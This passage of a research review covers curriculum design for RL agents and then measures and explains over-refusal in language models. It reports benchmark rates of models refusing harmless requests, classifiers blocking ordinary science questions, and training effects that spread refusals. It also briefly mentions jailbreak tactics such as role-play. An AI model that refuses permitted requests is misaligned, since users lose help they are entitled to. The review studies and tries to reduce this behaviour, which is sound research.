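where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half of the training uses random levels, this margin is 1. Regret can't be larger than 1 in that case, so the guarantee is empty. In the robust version of the method, the student trains only on replayed levels and the margin disappears, although the student learns from half as much data.

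The next table gives average scores on eight unfamiliar mazes, where 1 is the maximum, and on copies of 20 Formula One tracks, where a full lap earns 1,000 points minus a small penalty for time. All maze teachers could place up to 25 blocks.

| Training | Mazes | Formula One tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.4 | 341 |
| Lowest return | 0.0 | not tested |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| PAIRED with replay | 0.4 | 293 |
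| Prioritised level replay | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust version | 0.6 | 534 |

PAIRED did worse than random levels on both tasks, and adding replay only brought its results up to about the same as theirs. Choosing well among random levels worked better than learning to build levels from scratch. But this advantage depends on the task. When the teachers could place 50 blocks, random mazes were complex enough that students trained on them solved almost all of the test mazes, so a better teacher could improve little.

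Mediratta and colleagues later improved PAIRED. They rewarded the agents for varying their choices, tried a teacher that edits levels at random, and had the student imitate the antagonist, which could already solve the levels. With these changes, PAIRED beat the robust replay method at car racing and roughly matched the best method on mazes. The earlier failures therefore came at least partly from the difficulty of training the teacher, so they are weak evidence against regret as a goal.

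### Editing levels that are already useful

Random search gets less efficient as the number of possible levels grows, because very few of them suit a skilled student. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, a method that edits levels that have already proved useful. ACCEL trains the student on a high-regret level from the buffer, then makes a few random changes to the level, such as adding a block or moving the goal. It tests the student on the edited level without training on it, and keeps the level if its estimated regret is high. This works if small edits usually change the regret only a little.

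The mazes begin as empty rooms and fill up over many rounds of editing. After training, the researchers tested the students on random mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than those in training. Students trained with ACCEL solved 53% of them, compared with 25% for robust level replay, and all the other methods failed.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also trained a two-legged robot to walk over stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. Agents trained with ACCEL reached about 75% of the maximum score, almost three times as much as the next best method. They suggest that many of the possible courses were too hard to learn from, and that agents trained with other methods may have learned just to stay upright. An agent lost 100 points for falling, so standing still avoided the penalty but made no progress. If so, courses that were too hard too early made these agents excessively cautious, even though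 no adversary was attacking the robot.

Another experiment separated the effects of editing levels and starting with simple ones by editing levels that were initially random. Editing these levels worked better than only replaying levels. Starting with simple levels helped further, more for the walking robot than in the mazes. Developers can't always start this way, because an easy level may be hard to identify or build.

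### When the highest regret can't be reduced

A regret-maximising teacher can also get stuck on levels from which the student has nothing left to learn. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate this with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the end of one arm, and the student can't see which. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and choosing the wrong arm loses 1, so the student can do no better than guess, for an average of 0. An agent that knew where the goal was would score 1, so the student's regret stays at 1 however long it trains.

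Suppose the teacher can also set ordinary mazes, which give a reward of at most 0.9. The student's regret on these is never above 0.9, so the teacher always prefers the T-shaped ones. It ends up setting the left and right versions equally often, and the student never practises the ordinary mazes, where it could still improve. Learning stalls whenever the student can't improve on the levels with the highest regret, even if regret is lower on other levels.

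In another of their experiments, the student had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The teacher decided whether to reveal the answer, and multiplied the reward and penalty by ten when it stayed hidden. Guessing gives a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while regret can't exceed 2 when it is visible. The replay method trained the student almost entirely on levels with hidden answers. The student then failed even when it could see the correct lever, although its largest regret was as low as possible.

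Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains the student in rounds. After the first round, it freezes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the highest-regret levels. The next round excludes levels that look identical to those, and the student learns only in new situations. The largest regret overall stays as low as before, and the largest regret on the remaining levels cannot rise.

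They then tested this on simulated robots. The teacher could either disturb a walking robot or set a guessing task with large rewards and penalties. After training, the robots had to walk with no disturbance:

| Training | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Lowest return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

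Beukman and colleagues built these tasks to make the problem severe, and they note that it had rarely mattered in earlier tests, partly because many tasks have a policy that does well on every level. Using ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations each level can produce, which developers often don't know. But the problem could easily arise with language models. If a harmless user and a malicious one send exactly the same words, no single reply is best for both, and a teacher that kept choosing such requests would waste training in the same way.

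### Choosing levels that the student sometimes solves

Replay and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the student's own record. One common estimate is the best return the student has achieved on a level minus the return its critic predicts. Another averages how far the student's results exceed the critic's predictions, ignoring the moments when they fall short.

Both methods can badly misestimate regret. In an invented example, solving a level earns 1 point, and the student always solves the first of two levels. The critic's input covers only part of the maze, and it predicts 0.7. The first method then estimates the regret at 0.3, although the true value is 0. The second level is solvable, but the student has always failed it, and the critic predicts 0.1. The first method estimates the regret at −0.1, although the true value is 1. The algorithm would replay the level the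 student has already mastered.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found this pattern in practice. They tested both estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task, spread evenly from levels the student never solved to levels it always solved. The estimate based on the best return rose slightly with the success rate. It had no correlation with learnability, which they define as

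$$p\,(1-p)$$

where p is the share of attempts in which the student solves the level. Learnability is zero when the student always fails or always succeeds, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when it succeeds half of the time. The estimate based on the critic's errors correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that it often favoured mastered levels too.

If the scores in the three-level example are success rates, level A has a learnability of 0, B has 0.21 and C has 0.09. The rule picks B, as the regret-maximising teacher did, but doesn't need a second student.

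Their method, sampling for learnability, applies the rule directly. In the navigation task, it tests the student on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 100 with the highest learnability and trains on those for 50 updates, then draws a new set. Rutherford and colleagues compared the levels that each method chose, averaged over training:

| Levels | Success rate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, best-return estimate | 84% | 0.02 |
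| Replay, critic-error estimate | 85% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, best-return estimate | 97% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, critic-error estimate | 94% | 0.01 |
| Random levels, before selection | 69% | 0.01 |
| Selected for learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

The regret-based buffers consisted mostly of levels that the student could already solve. The random levels were harder on average but no more useful, because the student solved nearly all of them either every time or never. Levels that the student solved only some of the time were rare, so a method has to search for them. The search added little time because the test attempts need no gradients and can run in parallel. A training run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ordinary replay and 84 for the robust version.

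To judge each method by its weakest results, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found the ones where a given agent did worst, and retested it on those. With a single robot, all methods had similar average success over the full set, but sampling for learnability did better on the worst levels. With four robots sharing a space, sampling for learnability beat training on random levels, but the regret-based methods did not. It also did best on the worst-case test in two grid-world tasks. In mazes with fewer walls, the methods differed little.

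One comparison suggests that the problem was the estimates of regret rather than regret itself. When the researchers allowed only solvable levels and ranked them by the student's actual failure rate, which is close to true regret, the results with a single robot matched those of sampling for learnability. The same ranking did poorly when the pool included unsolvable levels, because it ranked those levels first.

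Learnability also has limitations. It is zero for a solvable level on which the student always fails, even though the student's regret there is at its maximum, so it offers no guarantee about the worst case. It also doesn't solve the problem of the T-shaped maze, where a student that guesses at random reaches the goal half of the time. This gives the maze the highest possible learnability, although there is nothing to learn. The formula applies only where each attempt ends in success or failure. For other tasks, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the rewards from repeated attempts.

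### Reasoning problems for language models

Developers have since applied the same idea to language models. A common way to train a model on maths problems is to have it write several answers to each question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove in *LILO* that most existing methods have this weakness. Their method gives priority to questions with high learnability. Across several models, training algorithms and sets of reasoning problems, it consistently reached higher final test accuracy, and could do so in a third of the training steps.

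A fixed set of questions eventually becomes too easy. *Frontier Learning* (2026) therefore uses a program to generate new problems with adjustable features, much as ACCEL generates mazes. The method keeps a buffer of problems at the edge of the model's ability, estimates regret from the answers the model has already written, and alters useful problems to find harder ones. On five puzzle, maths and graph tasks, with models from three families, it beat training on a fixed pool, training on random problems, and other adaptive methods. The gains were largest in long training runs, where the other methods stopped improving. On a task called DICE, its final score was 71.8, compared with 33.3 for a baseline.

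These results come from problems whose answers a program can check. In safety training, selecting by learnability could leave over-refusal in place. If a model always refuses a certain kind of harmless request, its success rate on those requests is zero, and so is their learnability. The rule would never select them, although they are where the model is most overcautious. Their regret would be high, because a helpful answer is possible and would score well. But selecting them more often would not be enough if the model still refused every time. The developer would also have to show the model examples of good answers, much as Mediratta and colleagues had the student imitate the antagonist.

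## How is over-refusal measured, and how common is it now?

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench* that prompts drawn at random from standard collections rarely trigger a wrongful refusal. Researchers therefore write harmless requests that look harmful and count how many a model refuses. The over-refusal rate is 100% minus the benign compliance rate, provided every reply counts as either a refusal or an answer. The measured rate depends heavily on which requests the test contains and how its designers classify partial answers.

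### Harmless questions with harmful twins

For XSTest, Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions by hand that resemble harmful requests in ten different ways, with 25 questions for each. Some contain a word with two meanings, while others concern violence in a video game, a historical atrocity or a fictional character's private data. The researchers also made 200 harmful versions with small edits. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process becomes one about killing a person. A model that answers everything gets a perfect score on the harmless questions but fails on the harmful ones.

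The researchers read every reply and labeled it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Any direct attempt to answer counts as full compliance, even if the answer is wrong. In a full refusal, the model declines or only suggests doing something else. A partial refusal combines refusing with answering. For example, one model, asked about killing time at an airport, first declined to promote harmful activities and then listed ways to pass the time.

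Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (a developer's standing instructions for every conversation), fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused 6% and partially refused 2%, mostly when asked about a fictional character's private data. By 2024, according to Cui and colleagues, Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all 250 questions properly, so the test had become too easy to distinguish between the better models.

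### Generating lookalikes in bulk

Cui and colleagues automated the writing of test prompts. For each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy, a language model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful prompts. The same model then rewrote each one as five prompts that were meant to be harmless but still provoke refusals. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. If they flagged a rewrite as unsafe, an unmoderated model answered it, and the prompt stayed in the test if the three models rated the answer safe. The finished test had 80,000 harmless prompts, plus 600 harmful ones to identify models that answer everything.

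Some of the 80,000 are probably harmful after all. In a comparison with expert labels, the voters passed 96% of the harmless prompts but also 16% of the harmful ones. If 10% of the rewrites were harmful, which Cui and colleagues treat as an upper limit, the harmful share of the finished test would be

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.16}{0.90\times 0.96+0.10\times 0.16}\approx 1.8\%$$

or about 1,450 prompts. This hardly matters for the full set. It could matter for OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a subset of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused. Models are more likely to refuse prompts that really are harmful, so labelling mistakes would tend to collect there.

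WildJailbreak, another collection from 2024, contains attacks that use tactics real users have tried to get around a model's safeguards, such as elaborate role-play. It also contains harmless requests that use the same tactics. A model that has learned to refuse anything built like an attack will refuse these too, even if it can answer a plain question that contains an alarming word.

### Scenarios and longer conversations

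*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extends XSTest in two ways. Its single-turn test, XSB, has 340 harmless and 240 harmful prompts. It adds types of prompt such as requests to translate an alarming sentence and questions from users in emotional distress. People labelled the replies in the same way as for XSTest. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused about 4% of the harmless prompts, Llama-3.3 about 5%, DeepSeek-Coder about 21%, and Qwen2-VL, a model for images and text, about 27%. Role-play and questions about fictional characters caused the most over-refusal.

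The multi-turn test, MS-XSB, consists of 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each, in settings such as a magical world or an ethics class. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of the prompts in the first five turns, but only 56% across all 20 turns. Qwen2-VL's rate fell from just under 40% to 27%.

These figures are much worse than the single-turn ones, but they don't measure quite the same thing. Many of the prompts are harmless only inside their fictional scenario. From the second turn on, the model received the new prompt and up to four of its own previous replies, but not the scenario description. If those replies no longer reflected the scenario, the model had little evidence that the next request was part of it, and a refusal could have been reasonable.

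### What counts as a refusal

A yes-or-no judge must count each partial refusal as either an answer or a refusal, and the choice can change the measured over-refusal rate substantially. Llama 2's rate on XSTest is 38% if partial refusals count as answers and 60% if they count as refusals. In XSB, DeepSeek-Coder never fully refused a question about a moral conflict but partially refused 29% of them, so a judge that counts only full refusals would have reported a rate of 0% on those questions.

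Cui and colleagues searched replies to the full OR-Bench set for typical refusal phrases. This method takes little compute, and its results differed from GPT-4's judgement by only 1.2 and 2.4 percentage points on samples from two models. But it can count a reply as a refusal when the reply opens with an apology and then helps, and it can miss a refusal that politely changes the subject. They used GPT-4 to judge replies to the hard subset and the harmful prompts.

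The choice of prompts matters more than the choice of judge. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested models on OR-Bench and on BOLD, a set of mostly innocuous prompts about people and social groups taken from Wikipedia. The table puts their over-refusal rates next to those of Cui and colleagues for the hard subset:

| Model | BOLD | OR-Bench | OR-Bench, hard subset |
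|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 8.9% | 10.4% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.8% | 11.1% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 31.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.3% | 7.9% | 80.0% |

These figures don't measure how often models refuse harmless requests in everyday use. If one harmless request in 200 resembled an OR-Bench prompt, and Llama-3-8B refused 11% of those and no others, it would wrongly refuse about one harmless request in 1,800. The hard subset is even less representative of everyday use because its designers chose prompts that models had already refused. It is useful for comparing models, but may be unfair to those whose refusals helped select the prompts.

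### The 2026 audit

Al Hasan and Biswas's May 2026 audit tested 21 open-weight models on prompts from OR-Bench, XSTest, BOLD and ToxiGen, which centres on hate speech. The models produced more than 7 million replies. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, two language models from different families, independently labelled each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one.

The next table shows some of the results on OR-Bench. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer, so it works like an attack success rate for plain requests:

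| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The median over-refusal rate was about 3%, and nine models were below 1%. Qwen-2.5-32B did almost perfectly on both over-refusal and harmful compliance, so low over-refusal does not require harmful compliance, at least on these prompts. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both. The audit's models are old by the standards of late 2026. Two of them derive from DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025.

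Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two failures (r = −0.03) and conclude that they are independent. That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends on one model, Airavata. Without it, the figures in their table give a correlation of about −0.4, which suggests a trade-off but could still be chance with so few models. Cui and colleagues had found a strong trade-off among 32 models, where those that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). The two studies disagree partly because they use different measures. A general tendency to refuse raises both of Cui's rates, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas also give credit to a model that responds safely to a harmful prompt without refusing, for example by correcting its premise.

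The two judges agreed closely on over-refusal (r = 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance (r = 0.36), especially when a reply combined a warning with some help. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.1% according to one judge and 1.1% according to the other. Once the prompts are fixed, over-refusal is therefore easier to measure reliably than harmful compliance.

The audit's XSTest rates are probably too low. They are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that Al Hasan and Biswas divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 harmless ones. Llama-3-8B's rate, for instance, is given as 4.22%, or 19 out of 450, but 19 out of 250 would be 7.6%.

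An average refusal rate can also hide higher rates on certain topics. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. In one example, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish.

### When rewording changes the answer

Two models can refuse equally often but differ in how predictable their refusals are. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested this with ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 prompts. They took 2,000 prompts from existing over-refusal tests and generated five paraphrases of each, then filtered out versions that had changed too much or too little. For every prompt a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had accepted and gave each pair a score:

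$$0.4\,D + 0.1\,P + 0.5\,U$$

D measures how far apart the two prompts' words are in meaning, according to the model's internal representation. P measures the difference in the probabilities the model gives those words, and U the difference in how surprising it finds each prompt as a whole. A refusal counts as "confused" if its five pairs average at least 0.75. The confusion rate is the share of refusals that meet this standard:

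| Model | Refusal rate | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused the same share of prompts but had very different confusion rates. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen refuses more consistently, but the formula makes that conclusion hard to accept as it stands. If a model refuses one prompt and accepts five almost identical ones, D, P and U are all near zero, so the clearest inconsistency gets the lowest score. The share of paraphrase groups with both refusals and answers would measure consistency more directly.

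An experiment by Yuan, Nie and colleagues gives better evidence that wording matters. They had a language model rephrase each XSB prompt to avoid the words most likely to trigger a refusal while keeping the prompt's intent. Compliance with harmless prompts rose from 86.8% to 97.5% for Llama-2-13B and from 91.6% to 98.7% for the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-2-13B's compliance with harmful prompts also rose, from 28.5% to 32.0%. A developer who tests only one wording of each request can therefore miss refusals that users will encounter.

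### What developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic test their models for over-refusal, mostly with their own prompts. OpenAI uses an automatic grader to check whether the model complied with benign requests from a standard set and a harder one. Its overview of GPT-6 Astra also compares models on challenging requests taken from real use and from people paid to attack the model. OpenAI reports that on these requests, GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to unsafe ones than GPT-5.6 Sol does and refuses unnecessarily less often.

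Anthropic describes over-refusal by Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as very low on its tests, which include prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. It also places Claude Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest rates. However, in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Each company chooses its own prompts and grader, so a rate that one calls "very low" cannot be compared with an improvement reported by the other.

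Users may also get refusals that come from classifiers rather than the model's own judgement. These are separate programs that Anthropic runs around Fable to watch for dangerous uses, and they can block a request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on about 8% of tasks in a general test, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These results are compatible with Anthropic's "very low", because that description concerns prompts on other subjects.

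Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers and expects them to keep blocking some harmless uses. They produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but they still trigger more easily than Opus 5's.

### From a refusal rate to its cause

The classifiers make it hard to trace a refusal back to training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. A user could therefore get a refusal from one and an answer from the other even though their training was identical.

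A system prompt can have a similar effect. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's system prompt, full refusals on XSTest fell from 38% to 14%. Cui and colleagues instead added an instruction to be helpful and safe. GPT-3.5-turbo's refusal rate then rose by about 55 percentage points on harmless prompts and 35 points on harmful ones, a bad tradeoff. The tradeoff was fairly good for Mistral-large, whose refusal rate rose by about 10 points on harmless prompts and 20 points on harmful ones.

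Even without safeguards or a system prompt, a finished model's behavior reflects its pretraining data, its safety examples, its reward and any attacks used in training. Al Hasan and Biswas argue that later training matters more than architecture because models from the same family behave alike. But in their ToxiGen results, over-refusal rose from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 17.1% in Llama-3-8B, then fell to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, and the differences between families were not statistically significant. Models in a family also usually share much of their pretraining, which could explain similar behavior. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, developers need to train versions of one model that differ only in that training, and test them on the same prompts with the same system prompt and judge.

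## Why does safety training spread refusal to harmless requests, and what limits it?

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) trained models that differed only in the number of safety examples they learned from. More examples made the models safer, but also made them refuse more harmless requests. Later work traced the spread of refusals to similarities between harmful and harmless prompts, and to the wording of the refusals.

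### The number of safety examples

Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a pretrained Meta model, on 20,000 ordinary instructions with good answers. They added between 0 and 2,000 safety examples, each pairing a harmful instruction with a safe reply from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal.

When trained without safety examples, the model gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples made its replies less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to make them much less harmful. But with 2,000, the model responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest.

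Standard tests of ability did not reveal this. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the model scored 77.2% when trained without safety examples and 77.1% when trained with 2,000.

How readily a model refuses requests with alarming wording depends mainly on how often such requests were refused in training. The 20,000 ordinary instructions probably included few of them, so nearly every alarming prompt in training came with a refusal, even though the largest set of safety examples made up only 9% of the data. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a similar cause, too few harmless lookalikes in the training data.

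Models given safety training on harmful questions complied with harmful commands more often than models trained on harmful commands did. Refusals spread to harmless requests with alarming words, but less reliably to harmful requests whose grammatical form differed from the training examples. This suggests that the models had learned to react partly to wording.

### How training on one prompt changes the reply to another

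*Discern Truth from Falsehood* repeats the experiment on newer models, training them on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. After training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B replied safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but all the models refused over 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose and fell together during training.

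The paper's explanation is that one set of parameters produces the replies to all prompts, so an update for one prompt also changes the replies to others. Suppose a training step teaches the model to give reply y to prompt x. For another prompt x′, the change is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y),\qquad K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

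Here π gives the model's probabilities for the first token (a word or part of one) of its reply. The analysis covers only this token because it largely determines whether the model refuses. η is the learning rate, and z is the list of raw scores, one per possible token, that the model converts into probabilities. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores for x, and A converts changes in the scores for x′ into changes in log-probability.

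K measures the similarity of the two prompts. It is large when changing the same parameters would strongly affect the replies to both. K is a matrix, so the researchers reduce it to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and divide by the same quantity for x′ paired with itself:

$$\frac{\lVert K(x',x)\rVert_F}{\lVert K(x',x')\rVert_F}$$

In an invented example, a model has two parameters and one refusal score. The first parameter responds to the word "kill" and the second to whether the target is a person. The gradient of the score is (2, 1) for a question about killing a person and (2, −1) for a question about killing a Python process. The dot product of the two gradients is 4 − 1 = 3, and each gradient's dot product with itself is 5, so their cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. A training step that raises the refusal score by 5 on the harmful question raises it by 3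 on the harmless one.

The researchers measured this similarity with 25 prompts each of three kinds: harmful, lookalike and ordinary. Harmful prompts and lookalikes were highly similar, and their similarity hardly changed during fine-tuning, so ordinary safety training did not teach the models to separate them. The measure captures the size of the effect but not its direction. It would be just as high if training on one prompt made refusals of the other less likely. However, the refusal rates rose together, which is evidence that training on one made refusals of the other more likely.

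Refusals also became more likely for a normal prompt. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was asked to describe how a hurricane forms, the total probability it gave to a fixed list of refusal phrases reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of fine-tuning. The model's refusal probability also rose sharply on a set of 300 general prompts. In the two larger models, the probability for the hurricane prompt fluctuated only slightly.

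### Separating the lookalikes first

The proposed remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a training stage of less than a minute before standard safety training. It uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones, along with 500 harmful prompts. The stage trains the network to make its activations, the numbers it computes partway through processing a prompt, more similar within each group and less similar between groups. The pairs that are hardest to separate get the most weight, and the later layers stay frozen.

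The table compares standard safety training, the same training with the XSTest lookalikes added to the data, and contrastive refinement. Benign compliance is an average over four test sets that supplied no training prompts. For the last column, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's replies to general instructions with those of the standard model, so 50% means equal quality.

| Model | Training | Benign compliance | Safe replies to harmful prompts | Preferred over standard |
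|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 77.5% | 72% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Lookalikes added | 77.5% | 77% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Contrastive | 88.3% | 81% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 72.0% | 95% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lookalikes added | 77.5% | 95% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Contrastive | 88.0% | 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 81.8% | 93% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Lookalikes added | 81.8% | 91% | 49.7% |
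| Llama-3-8B | Contrastive | 91.5% | 91% | 46.0% |

Contrastive refinement raised compliance with harmless requests by 10 to 16 points. Safety improved by 9 points on the smallest model and fell by 1 or 2 points on the others. The compliance gain on the smallest model is uncertain, because the paper gives its compliance on OR-Bench as 83% in one place and 93% in another (the table uses the lower figure). The researchers also chose the length of the contrastive stage by comparing scores on the same test sets.

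In the two larger models, the improvement came with lower response quality. Llama-3-8B also lost 6 points on OpenBookQA and 5 on the harder part of ARC, both science quizzes. Qwen2.5-7B gained 8 points on the same part of ARC, so the effect on knowledge varies between models.

The paper claims to prove that pushing activations apart must reduce K. According to the proof, if the later layers are frozen, the size of K is at most a constant times a weighted dot product of the two prompts' activations, plus a small error. This can't be true in general, because the dot product is negative when the activations point in opposite directions, and the size of K is never negative. The mistake is replacing a product of two lengths with a dot product, which can be much smaller. The support for the method therefore comes from its experiments, in which harmful prompts and lookalikes became much less similar,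 though the lookalikes measured came from the set used for training.

### Matching harmless examples to harmful ones

Adding the XSTest lookalikes directly to the fine-tuning data raised average compliance on only one of the three models. Results from Xue and colleagues suggest that harmless examples help most when they resemble the harmful prompts in the same training set, which may explain the limited gain.

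A harmful prompt usually has harmless parts. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the phrase "create a video" and a polite plea for help. Training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, so the model can learn to refuse in response to these harmless parts, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest. A version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 4% of these cleaned prompts before safety training, and all of them after training on harmful prompts alone. When ordinary examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% when GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts until only the general topic remained. Refusals were rarer when the prompts were less similar to the harmful ones, as the account based on K predicts.

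Xue and colleagues then gave the model helpful answers to 248 prompts of this kind, in place of about 22,000 general examples:

| Model | Harmless examples | Refusal of harmless requests | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 22,000 general | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 | 248 matched | 28.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 22,000 general | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 248 matched | 28.5% | 3.2% |

These are averages over five harmless test sets and three harmful ones. Llama 3 refused 96% of a set of school maths problems with general examples and 1% with matched examples. The gain could be smaller for a model with milder over-refusal, which would have less room to improve. Even with matched examples, both models still refused more than half of the prompts in the hard subset of OR-Bench.

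The increase in attack success may be partly an artefact, because Xue and colleagues counted every reply without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the reply was safe.

### The wording of the refusal

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the replies and kept the prompts the same. They split each refusal into a statement, such as an apology for being unable to help, and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They trained four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection, using different parts of the refusal as the target.

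The table shows compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, measured on XSTest and OKTest. The grader counted any reply that contained a refusal or disclaimer as a refusal. In the last column, the rationale names the specific act, such as counterfeiting money.

| Model | Statement only | Statement and rationale | Rationale only | Rationale naming the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 40% | 65% | 75% |
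| Mistral-7B | 55% | 52% | 76% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 48% | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 47% | 71% | 76% |

Dropping the statement from the full refusal raised compliance by 20 to 25 points, and naming the act added another 5 to 10. A one-sentence rationale, about as short as the statement, worked roughly as well as the full rationale, so length doesn't explain the difference. The pattern also held for models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

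Models trained on rationales alone were slightly less safe on one set of plainly harmful requests, complying with 3 to 6% of them, compared with 0 to 3% after training on full refusals. When the rationale named the act, they complied with 5 to 8%. Across four sets of harder prompts, including some written to get around safeguards, all four models complied slightly less often on average after training on rationales alone than after training on full refusals.

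Much of the harm came from repeating the same opening. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, Llama's benign compliance fell from 65% to 45%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. The other models lost 6 to 24 points. This fits the learning-dynamics account, in which refusals that all begin with the same few words make every harmful example raise the probability of the same first token, and the increases add up on any similar prompt. Rationales begin differently depending on the request, so their effects are less likely to accumulate.

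Varying the apology helped less than removing it. With 15 different wordings, compliance rose by 8 to 15 points on three models and stayed the same on Gemma. Mistral's compliance with one set of harmful prompts also rose, from 1% to 10%. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that its experiments could not separate the effect of refusing from that of repetition, because they compared training on refusals with 1 or 154 distinct wordings to training on 1,000 distinct answers.

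In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the statement only to refusals of harmful prompts that contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless prompts containing it fell from 88% to 72%, while its compliance with prompts about drugs, killing or stealing hardly changed. Compliance with prompts about money, however, fell from 60% to 42%, and it also fell when the chosen word was "drug", "kill" or "steal".

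Rationales also weakened the effect of dose that Bianchi and colleagues had found. When Kim and Kim increased the safety examples from 256 to 2,048, benign compliance changed as follows:

| Model | Statement only | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% → 18% | 65% → 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% → 43% | 76% → 66% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% → 39% | 68% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% → 19% | 71% → 56% |

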